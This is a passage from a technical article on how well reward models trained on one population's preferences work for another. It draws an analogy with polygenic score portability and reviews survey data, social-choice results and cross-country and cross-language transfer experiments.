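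At R = 0.588, the angle is 54 degrees. The two wedges cover 108 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the reward model disagrees with the annotator 30 percent of the time and its accuracy is 70 percent. In general,

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(R)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. Li (2018), in *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)*, describes the same formula as a way to make correlations easier to understand. If the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.40, a father of above-average height has a 63.1 percent chance of having a son of above-average height.

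Assuming a mean of zero is reasonable because the choice of which response to label A is arbitrary. Normality is a stronger assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses it in one example, drawing the utilities of random responses from a normal distribution, which makes the differences between them normal too. The conversion will be less accurate for a dataset that mixes many near-ties with many pairs in which one response is useless.

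An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to an R² of 0.35, and 60 percent to 0.10, so a fall from 70 to 60 percent leaves 28 percent of the original R². The fall halves the reward model's advantage over random guessing, which roughly halves R and so leaves about a quarter of R².

| Accuracy in the source population | R² | Accuracy after losing half of R² | Accuracy after losing 78% of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
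| 60% | 0.10 | 57% | 55% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 64% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 69% | 62% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 73% | 65% |

Martin and colleagues found an average loss of 78 percent for polygenic scores in people of African ancestry. An equivalent loss would lower a reward model's accuracy from 70 percent to about 59 percent. This is a conversion of units, not a forecast, but it shows that a severe loss can look like a difference of 11 points.

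Large changes in R² also occur within one population. By this conversion, the drop from 74 to 67 percent that Bai and colleagues saw on harder pairs was a 45 percent loss of R². A fair comparison between populations therefore needs pairs of similar difficulty.

### The agreement ceiling

Two annotators from the same population share u but have separate personal leanings, so their preferences have a correlation of c. If half of the variance is shared, c is 0.5, and by the conversion formula they agree 67 percent of the time.

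A perfect reward model for this population would score responses exactly by u. Its correlation with one annotator's preference would be √0.5, or 0.71, and its accuracy would be 75 percent. No single reward function can do better, because the most accurate prediction for each pair is the majority's choice. The perfect model would still predict an annotator's choices better than a second annotator would, because the second annotator's choices also reflect personal leanings. A reward model with 70 percent accuracy is fairly close to this ceiling, with an R² of 0.35 out of a possible 0.50.

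The ceiling applies only to a reward function that gives a response the same score for every user. Some of e is lasting personal taste, which a model with information about the user could predict, and the rest is inconsistency, which the model could not predict. Asking the same people the same question twice would help to separate the two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a rough estimate of how much preference is shared. They trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, with wider ranges reflecting more disagreement in the data. They calculated the fraction of the variance in scores that the text explains. On Anthropic's comparisons, this fraction was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two datasets together.

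If these fractions are treated as values of c, the agreement ceiling for helpfulness is about 89 percent. But a second version of the method, which assumed a different distribution of scores, gave a fraction of 0.63 for the same data, which implies a ceiling of 79 percent. Both ceilings may be too high, because the calculation includes variation between responses to different prompts, which annotators never compare.

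The drop in the combined data is more reliable, because it appeared in both versions. Annotators in the helpfulness task rewarded answers that those in the harmlessness task often rejected, and the training data did not record which task a comparison came from. A standard reward model trained on helpfulness alone correctly predicted 72.6 percent of the helpfulness comparisons, and one trained on both datasets predicted 68.2 percent. Adding the second criterion lowered R² by 31 percent. Pooling two populations with opposed preferences could have a similar effect.

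### A worked case

Suppose that a reward model has 70 percent accuracy in the source population, the two shared utilities have a correlation of 0.8, the tracking factor is 0.81, and the two populations have equal agreement ceilings. Relative accuracy is then

$$0.8^2 \times 1 \times 0.81 = 0.52$$

R² falls from 0.35 to 0.18, and pairwise accuracy from 70 to about 64 percent.

Adding annotators from the source population can raise accuracy in the target population only to a limit. If c is 0.5 in both populations, a reward model that tracked source utility perfectly on every prompt would have 69 percent accuracy in the target population, because ρ is still 0.8. A reward model that tracked the target population's shared utility perfectly would reach 75 percent. Source data can therefore close at most five of the 11 points between 64 and 75 percent, and the other six require information about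 the target population.

Accuracy can also mislead when the ceilings differ. If people in the target population agreed more, with c₂ at 0.7, the same reward model would be 67 percent accurate there instead of 64, but the ceiling would be 82 percent, so the model would fall further short of it. With c₂ at 0.3, the model would be only 61 percent accurate, but the ceiling would be 68. Unless a study measures agreement within each population, its readers can't tell whether low accuracy is due to a poor model for that population or to disagreement among its people.

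In this example, accuracy depends less on the assumption about errors than on the value of ρ. If m had a correlation of 0.1 with the part of utility specific to the target, accuracy would be about 65 percent, and with a correlation of −0.1 it would be about 62 percent. Such correlations are plausible because a reward model starts from a language model trained on text by many kinds of people.

### Why equally accurate models can differ elsewhere

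Two reward models can be equally accurate in the source population and lose different amounts of accuracy in the target population. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may rely on different features, and the source data give no reason to prefer one to another.

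D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a polygenic score for pressure inside the eye. Because of linkage, such a score needs only one variant from each cluster of neighbors, and the choice of variant hardly affects performance in the source population. They built 1,000 scores with different choices of variants, using data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The scores performed almost equally well on other British participants but varied far more on participants classed as "non-British." The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The usual rule for choosing variants gave slightly better results in the British group but no advantage in the other.

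In the three-factor model, these scores have similar values of t₁ and different values of t₂. Suppose a response's length and its number of examples each correlate at 0.80 with source utility. Some training runs may produce a reward model that scores length, and others one that scores the number of examples. If the correlations on the target's prompts are 0.72 for length and 0.50 for examples, the tracking factor is 0.81 for the first model and 0.39 for the second, a difference that testing on more source annotators would not reveal.

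Reward models vary in this way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each. At the largest size they trained this way, the 25 reward models averaged 69.2 percent accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

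Some of that disagreement is probably harmless, since the best few of the 16 responses may be nearly tied. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement grew as they trained a language model to maximize one reward model's scores, which moved the language model's responses away from those in the training data. This shows how much reward models can diverge, but the experiment didn't vary the people judging the responses, so it doesn't measure how much reward models would diverge across cultures.

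The choice of starting model can have a more systematic effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships.

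To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. The tests used one-word answers, which differ greatly from ordinary chatbot responses, but the result shows that a reward model's errors can have a consistent direction. If people in the target population care more about relationships than people in the source population do, a Gemma-based model might lose less accuracy than a Llama-based one trained on the same choices.

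A transfer test of one reward model therefore gives only one of a range of possible results. Repeating the test with several seeds and starting models would show how much of the loss comes from the populations and how much from the particular model.

### What training learns from people who disagree

The three-factor model assumes that the training target is a population's average preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the learned scores rank responses by average utility if personal leanings follow the same distribution for every response and are independent from one response to the next. Cultural differences can easily violate these conditions, because whole groups may lean the same way on a particular kind of response.

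Suppose that half of the annotators care a great deal about frankness and the other half don't care at all. Three notes, A, B and C, run from the frankest to the most apologetic. The utility gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 4 for the first half of the annotators and 0 for the second. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A beats B in 74 percent of the pooled choices, and B beats C equally often. Scores that fit those figures must predict that A beats C 89 percent of the time. The true figure is 75 percent, because half of the annotators still choose at random.

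*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that one Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of several. *MiCRo* (2025) calls the result systematic underfitting. More data from the same mixture will not remove the underfitting.

Training has to settle on some compromise. Its pushes on the score of a response y cancel out when the predicted average win rate against the other candidates, z, equals the actual one:

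$$\underset{z}{\text{average}}\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_y - r_z)}} = \underset{z}{\text{average}}\; P(y \succ z)$$

The right side is the Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The left side rises with r_y, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for the ideal case of unlimited data and a separate score for every response.

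A Borda count records how often people prefer a response but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training would teach the chatbot to leave the grants out, even though the few students who need them would lose far more than the others gain. They also see an argument for using the Borda count, since giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

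The response with the highest Borda count can be one that no group strongly favors. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group loves long summaries, an equally large group loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Average utility is highest for long and short summaries, but medium ones narrowly have the highest Borda count, winning 50.3 percent of comparisons with the other lengths, against 49.8 percent for long or short ones. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, similarly warns that a single reward fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds.

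The Borda count also depends on the candidate responses. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about two responses, and a third is rarely shown. Raising the third's share of the candidates from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data and unchanged preferences. Shirali and colleagues mainly analyze a method that trains the chatbot directly on comparisons, but they note that similar results apply to reward models. Two companies could therefore get different rankings from the same people by showing them different responses.

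Some patterns of preference fit no ranking. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the annotator pool grows. The three-factor model gives each population one shared utility, which rules out cycles, so its agreement ceiling may be unreachable where cycles are common.

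Real reward models have a further limit, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. This can happen because fitting the comparisons that dominate the data can push the scores for an unrelated pair in the wrong direction. The proof covers models that add up fixed features of a response, and later work extends it to richer models. The proof doesn't establish how often such errors happen.

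Ordinary comparisons can't show how far training has moved a reward model from average utility. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 percent prefer B by 1 unit, so the average favors A by 0.2. Another population is the same except that the 40 percent prefer B by 5 units, so the average favors B by 1.4. If people always pick the response they prefer, both populations choose A 60 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

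Comparisons carry more information when they are linked to the person who made them. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone cannot identify this mix and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also argue for three-way comparisons in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Linked pairs and longer rankings both show which preferences occur together in the same person, which a pool of unlinked choices does not.

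## Surveys and preference datasets: how much populations differ

The three-factor model requires estimates of how closely the shared preferences of two populations match (ρ) and how much of each population's preferences its members have in common (c). Researchers collected evidence on both by asking people in several countries to choose between AI responses or to describe the AI they want. They found wide disagreement within every country and smaller differences between countries.

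### Choosing between responses in five countries

In the largest such survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population by age, gender, education and region.

A smaller study, with about 200 people per country, had suggested that two dimensions of values matter most when people judge a chatbot's responses. The dimensions come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize individual autonomy.

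The main survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote several short responses reflecting different values. The researchers chose three by hand, one from each end of a dimension and a balanced one. The two dimensions above covered 70 percent of the prompts, and individualism and gender roles covered the rest. Llama wrote a fourth response, the default, without any instruction about values. Participants read translations in their own language, except for half of those in India, who used English. Each participant saw 20 prompts and picked a favorite from the four responses to each.

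Zhang and colleagues scored a choice as 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They excluded choices of the default and averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country the averages clustered around the middle, but many people fell clearly into each of the four possible combinations, such as traditional and self-expressive.

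The distributions looked similar across countries, and the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, even though they do separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too ordinary to reveal such differences. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, which rarely come up in everyday requests such as writing a wedding toast.

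Some of the spread within countries is probably chance. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant saw about seven prompts on each. Americans picked the default 61 percent of the time, so a typical American's average on each dimension is based on roughly three choices. If everyone chose at random among the other three responses, these averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. The spread therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting taste rather than inconsistency.

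Countries differed most clearly in how often people picked the default: 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random picks would give 25 percent. People in India may like Llama's usual style less, but translation may also have made the responses harder to tell apart and pushed choices closer to random. The default could still be the most popular response in India, since the other three shared the remaining 65 percent. If so, a reward model trained on American choices might correctly rank the default first for India but greatly overestimate its lead.

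### Many people judging the same prompt

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset called Community Alignment, which covers far more prompts than the survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns, choosing among four responses at each turn. Zhang and colleagues instructed them to rely only on their own opinion. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. Llama generated most of the candidate responses from a prompt that called for diverse values.

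At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap makes it possible to estimate how often annotators agree, which can't be done with one annotator per prompt. For example, if seven of ten people prefer the first of two responses, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of people, or 53 percent, agree. If average pairwise agreement over many prompts were 60 percent, the conversion formula would give a c of about 0.31 and an agreement ceiling of about 69 percent.

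The dataset also links choices made by the same annotator, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, so researchers can look for groups of people with similar tastes.

Unlike the survey participants, the annotators are not representative of their countries. They had to know some English to read the task instructions. Of those in India, 69 percent were men, 74 percent were under 35, and about 82 percent had completed post-secondary education. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. If educated Indians who know English have tastes more like Americans' than other Indians do, the dataset will understate the difference between the two countries.

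### Who gets asked

PRISM, an earlier dataset, covers more countries with fewer people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant completed a survey, then had about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect."

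Kirk and colleagues first asked whether different people talk about different things, which matters because the prompts affect both ρ and how well a reward model tracks preferences. They sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested for links between these topics and personal characteristics. Of these tests, 11 percent were significant, compared with the roughly 1 percent expected by chance. For example, Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But most groups of very similar prompts came from a mix of people at least as diverse as random sampling would produce. Differences in prompts therefore seem modest, at least among English-speaking online workers.

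Model rankings differed by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this may be noise, because rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model could gain places in a region because it handled the topics popular there well.

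The third analysis used a simulation to test how much it matters who is in the sample. A small group picked the model it rated highest, and everyone else had to use that model. Groups of 10 or 20 people were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the American sample, groups made up only of men made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make slightly better choices than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who were not white, so an average over the whole population can hide a loss for a minority.

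No single model was most people's first choice. When the most popular model appeared alongside three others picked at random, American participants rated it highest 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

### What people say they want

Participants in PRISM also described in their own words how an AI system should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) coded the 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of answers, and no other value reached 25 percent. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought AI systems were avoiding.

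People's other wishes conflicted. Among those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Among those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also compared groups. People from Latin America were 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. Differences within countries could be nearly as large. Men were about 12 points less likely than others to ask for warmth and helpfulness, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. These results can only suggest hypotheses, because the researchers tested many characteristics against 13 outcomes without predicting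 the results in advance. Two people coding the same answers also agreed only moderately.

The evidence is thinnest outside the West. PRISM's figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the participants came from only one country in Africa and two in South America. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

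People's stated preferences are also a weak guide to their choices. In PRISM, the qualities participants called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a response. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 of the conversations and found two in which the user had picked the response with the most errors. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favor the errors, even if the users had said they valued truthfulness.

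### How much of the variation is between countries

Across the five countries in the Community Alignment survey, country explains only about 3 percent of the variance in whether a person picked the default on a given prompt, even though the average rate was 61 percent in the United States and 35 percent in India. The other 97 percent is variation within countries, including differences between prompts.

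Other surveys give similar figures. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries about using chatbots for emotional support. About 20 percent had done so in France, Germany and the Netherlands, compared with 59 percent in the United Kingdom. Those who had used chatbots this way rated them on five-point scales. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, education, religion and social status, country accounted for 4.2 percent of the remaining variance in perceived benefits, 5.0 percent in use and 6.1 percent in trust.

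The country figures alone don't establish Amat-Lefort and colleagues' conclusion that demographics explain most of the variation. The 94 to 96 percent not explained by country includes every difference between people that the questionnaire missed, as well as inconsistent answers. The country share might also be larger in a sample with non-Western countries. The ratings concern chatbots in general, so they don't show which of two responses people would choose.

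Population differences explain slightly more of the variance in one opinion measured across a wider range of countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to the same chatbot in their own language and rated how humanlike it seemed, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. This gap explains only about 7 percent of the variance because ratings varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of about 1.2.

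In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave some of their 2,400 participants in six countries a chatbot with a human name, an informal tone and a warmer manner. These changes didn't raise trust everywhere, and features that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce them in another. Such differences in how people respond to the same change are closer to what ρ measures than differences in average ratings are.

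Preferences also depend on where the scenario in the prompt is set. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied conflicts between local customs and personal preferences, such as whether a dinner guest in India should wait for the host or start while the food is hot. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The country in the scenario predicted the answers best, followed by the participant's own country. Age and gender had little effect.

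Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country. If a company asks Americans to judge responses about Indian dinner customs, the Americans may agree with one another more than Indians would, and the company could wrongly conclude that the custom is settled. The study averaged 40 participants per country, and a language model wrote the personal preferences, so the finding should be tested with more people and their own dilemmas.

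### Cultural distance

Genetic distance let researchers study the decline in polygenic scores' accuracy without sorting people into a few ancestry groups. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) created a similar scale for countries in *Beyond WEIRD Psychology*. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most psychological data. Their measure, cultural distance, applies a population-genetic index called F_ST to the World Values Survey, treating each question as a position in the genome and each possible answer as an allele.

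F_ST is the share of all variation that lies between populations:

$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_S}{H_T}$$

For a survey question, H_T is the probability that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers. H_S is the same probability for two people from the same country, averaged over the countries.

Take two equally weighted countries and one question: is religion very important in your life? Suppose that 80 percent of people say yes in the first country and 40 percent in the second, so that 60 percent do in the combined population. Two people from the combined population differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 within the first country and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 within the second, for an average of 0.40. F_ST is then

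$$\frac{0.48 - 0.40}{0.48} = 0.17$$

Even with a gap of 40 percentage points, 83 percent of the variation is within the countries. The same calculation with five countries gives the 3 percent figure for the default response.

The full measure combines many questions, and the original version used answers from 170,247 people in 85 countries, according to *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of international students in an American business program. On this measure, the students' home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. If every question had two possible answers, and the shares of people choosing a given answer in the two countries were equally far above and below 50 percent, these distances would correspond to gaps of about 16 and 44 percentage points.

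It is not yet clear how well cultural distance predicts reactions to AI. In the ten-country study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how humanlike its participants considered the chatbot. With only ten countries, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time.

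Cultural distance is also cruder than the genetic distance in the Los Angeles study, which was calculated separately for each person. Everyone in a country gets the same cultural distance, including people whose values are closer to those of the source population than to their neighbors'. The measure also includes questions that may have nothing to do with a given prompt. Two countries could be far apart because of their views on religion, while people in both prefer the same reply to a cousin's wedding invitation. This is plausible because, in the Community Alignment survey, value dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them on everyday prompts. Finally, the distances depend on which survey years are used. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a reanalysis of repeated psychology experiments, uses data from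 1981 to 2017 where possible and the original version of the measure for the remaining countries.

### From differences in values to losses in accuracy

Even a perfect measure of how much two populations differ would not show how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on one and applied to the other. Suppose two equally large populations compare responses A and B. If individual preferences have a standard deviation of 1 within each population, and population accounts for 5 percent of the total variance, the two average preferences are about 0.46 apart.

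If the averages are 0.23 and −0.23, 59 percent of the first population prefers A, but 41 percent of the second does. A reward model that learned the first population's favorite would be wrong for most people in the second. If the averages are 1.23 and 0.77 instead, 89 percent of the first population and 78 percent of the second prefer A, so the same favorite suits most people in both. Population accounts for 5 percent of the variance in both cases.

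Small differences between countries can matter even when people within each country disagree widely. When a population is almost evenly split over two responses, a slight shift in average preference is enough to reverse the majority. Researchers can't tell how often this happens from average scores on value dimensions. They need people in both populations to judge the same pairs of responses, as participants did in the Community Alignment survey.

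Surveys also can't measure the tracking factor, because it depends on what a particular reward model has learned. For example, a model that scores responses by their length could lose accuracy even between two populations with identical preferences. Polygenic scores likewise lost accuracy in the genetic simulations, even though every causal variant had the same effect in all populations. Comparing the populations' average traits could not have predicted that loss.

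## Experiments that train on one population and test on another

Geneticists measure portability by building a score on one population and testing it on another. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing this with reward models. It tested two existing reward models on the choices of people in seven countries, then trained both models further on each country's choices.

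### Reward models in seven countries

The choices come from PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot answers to their own messages. Oh and colleagues paired the answers and treated the higher-rated one as preferred. In one pair, the ratings were 94 and 93. They trained on data from 85 percent of each country's participants and tested on data from the other 15 percent. One reward model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and the other from Tülu 3, a newer family of open models.

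| Country | OpenAssistant, no country data | OpenAssistant, country data | OpenAssistant, tuned SCPO | Tülu 3, no country data | Tülu 3, country data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 52.2% |
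| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 65.7% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 63.4% | 61.5% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 62.6% | 62.9% |

*Pairwise accuracy on PRISM participants from each country, from Oh and colleagues. SCPO is their training method, described below.*

Without training on country data, the OpenAssistant model was barely better than guessing in Mexico and reached 64.1 percent accuracy in South Africa. Training on each country's comparisons raised average accuracy from 58.6 to 62.1 percent. By the conversion formula, this 3.5-point gain roughly doubles R², from 0.07 to 0.14.

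### Learning from disagreement

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, or SCPO, uses the original reward model (the "general" model) to decide which of a country's comparisons to train on and how much each should count. A filter keeps a comparison only if the general model gave the participant's choice a probability below a threshold, τ:

$$P_{\text{general}}(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) < \tau$$

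When τ is 0.5, only comparisons that contradict the general model remain. SCPO then multiplies the training penalty for each comparison by a weight based on the general model's scores:

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\; 1\right)$$

Suppose the general model scores the frank wedding note at 1.5 and the apologetic one at 0.4, and a participant in Chile picks the apologetic one. The general model gave that choice a probability of 25 percent, so the comparison passes the filter. If β is 1, its weight is e^(−1.1), or 0.33. If the frank note had scored 4 points higher than the apologetic one, the weight would be 0.02.

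Oh and colleagues reason that a strong disagreement is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion. One of the responses with the strongest disagreement was an answer about cheesecake that ended in stray computer code. But the weights depend only on the size of the disagreement, so they would also suppress a preference that a whole country holds strongly when the general model predicts the opposite.

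Using the filter without weights, with τ at 0.5, lowered average accuracy to 46.9 percent, which is worse than guessing. The resulting models had largely learned to reverse the general model's choices. They were right on 63 percent of the comparisons it had got wrong, but the overall figure implies that they were right on only about 36 percent of those it had got right.

A contradiction is also weak evidence of a cultural difference. Even a perfect reward model for a country with an agreement ceiling of 75 percent would contradict a quarter of its people's choices. Many of the comparisons that pass the filter therefore probably reflect individual taste or carelessness.

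The filter and weights together gave 62.7 percent with the default settings and 63.4 percent after tuning. The tuned threshold was 0.7, which also lets in comparisons where the general model slightly favored the participant's choice. In a separate check, comparisons chosen by the filter gave 63.7 percent, while a random selection of the same size with the same weights gave 60.3 percent, so the choice of comparisons seems to matter. Oh and colleagues describe no separate validation set. If they chose the settings using the test comparisons, the tuned figures are somewhat too high.

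### Error bars and cultural distance

The error bars for the OpenAssistant models trained on country data or with tuned SCPO range from 0.1 to 1.5 points. They come from three training runs that shuffled the data differently, so they leave out the larger uncertainty from which people happened to be in the test set.

Mexico's single-run percentages are all multiples of 1/122, which implies a test set of 122 comparisons. A simple 95 percent confidence interval around its 51.6 percent runs from about 43 to 61 percent, and the nine-point gain from country data amounts to about 11 comparisons. The real uncertainty is larger because each participant supplied several comparisons. A country with 40 participants would have only six people in its test set, so one person with unusual tastes could noticeably change the result.

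Average accuracy was higher in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which usually come out close to the United States in value surveys, than in the other four countries. With the OpenAssistant model, the averages before training on country data were 58.9 and 58.3 percent. With Tülu 3, they were 65.5 and 60.3 percent, but more than half of that gap came from Mexico. English is the main language in the three closer countries and all of the data are in English, so fluency could explain some of the gap.

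The two reward models' rankings of the seven countries had a rank correlation of only 0.36, so some of the order must come from the particular model or from chance. Low accuracy in Mexico could also mean that its participants chose between closer alternatives. PRISM can't be used to check this, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same pair as anyone else, which leaves the agreement ceilings unknown.

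Oh and colleagues left out the United States and the United Kingdom because they consider those countries' views to be the majority view. The study therefore has no accuracy figure for the source population, which is needed to calculate a relative accuracy like those in the genetic studies. An accuracy of 58.6 percent would be a large loss if the same model got 70 percent on Americans, but no loss if it got 58 percent.

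It is also unclear how much of the gain from country data comes from learning that country's preferences. Oh and colleagues tested each country's model only on that country. Training on PRISM data from any country might help a reward model with PRISM's prompts and style of rating, and testing the Canadian model on Mexican participants would show whether it does. The Tülu 3 results suggest that a lack of local preferences wasn't the OpenAssistant models' main weakness. Tülu 3 without country data slightly outperformed the OpenAssistant models trained on it, and adding country data raised Tülu 3's average by only 0.3 points.

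### Transfer between languages

Earlier experiments applied reward models trained in one language to another, mainly to avoid the cost of collecting preferences in each. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages: English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. They used each reward model to improve a language model in each of the other five languages, for 30 combinations in total, and measured how often judges preferred the improved model to the original.

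When a larger language model was the judge, the improved models won 58.8 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if nothing had changed. Human judges, who covered only some of the combinations, preferred the improved model more than 70 percent of the time in the best cases. English was often the best source language. A reward model trained on another language sometimes worked better than one trained on the target language.

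Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because of proxy features. A Spanish reward model may have learned to favor certain Spanish words, and a Spanish language model can raise its score by using them. An English reward model's quirks are harder to exploit in Spanish. The direct evidence is slight. Word counts explained 65 percent of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63 percent in another.

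Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found a clearer advantage for training on English. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a reward model on each language's version, including the original English. On a translated benchmark, the English reward models beat those trained on the target language by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. Hong and colleagues attribute this to English training preserving more of what the underlying multilingual model had already learned.

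The averages don't show how much the results varied by type of prompt. On Chinese reasoning questions, the English reward models were 17 to 27 points more accurate than the Chinese ones, but on ordinary Chinese chat they were 11 to 14 points less accurate.

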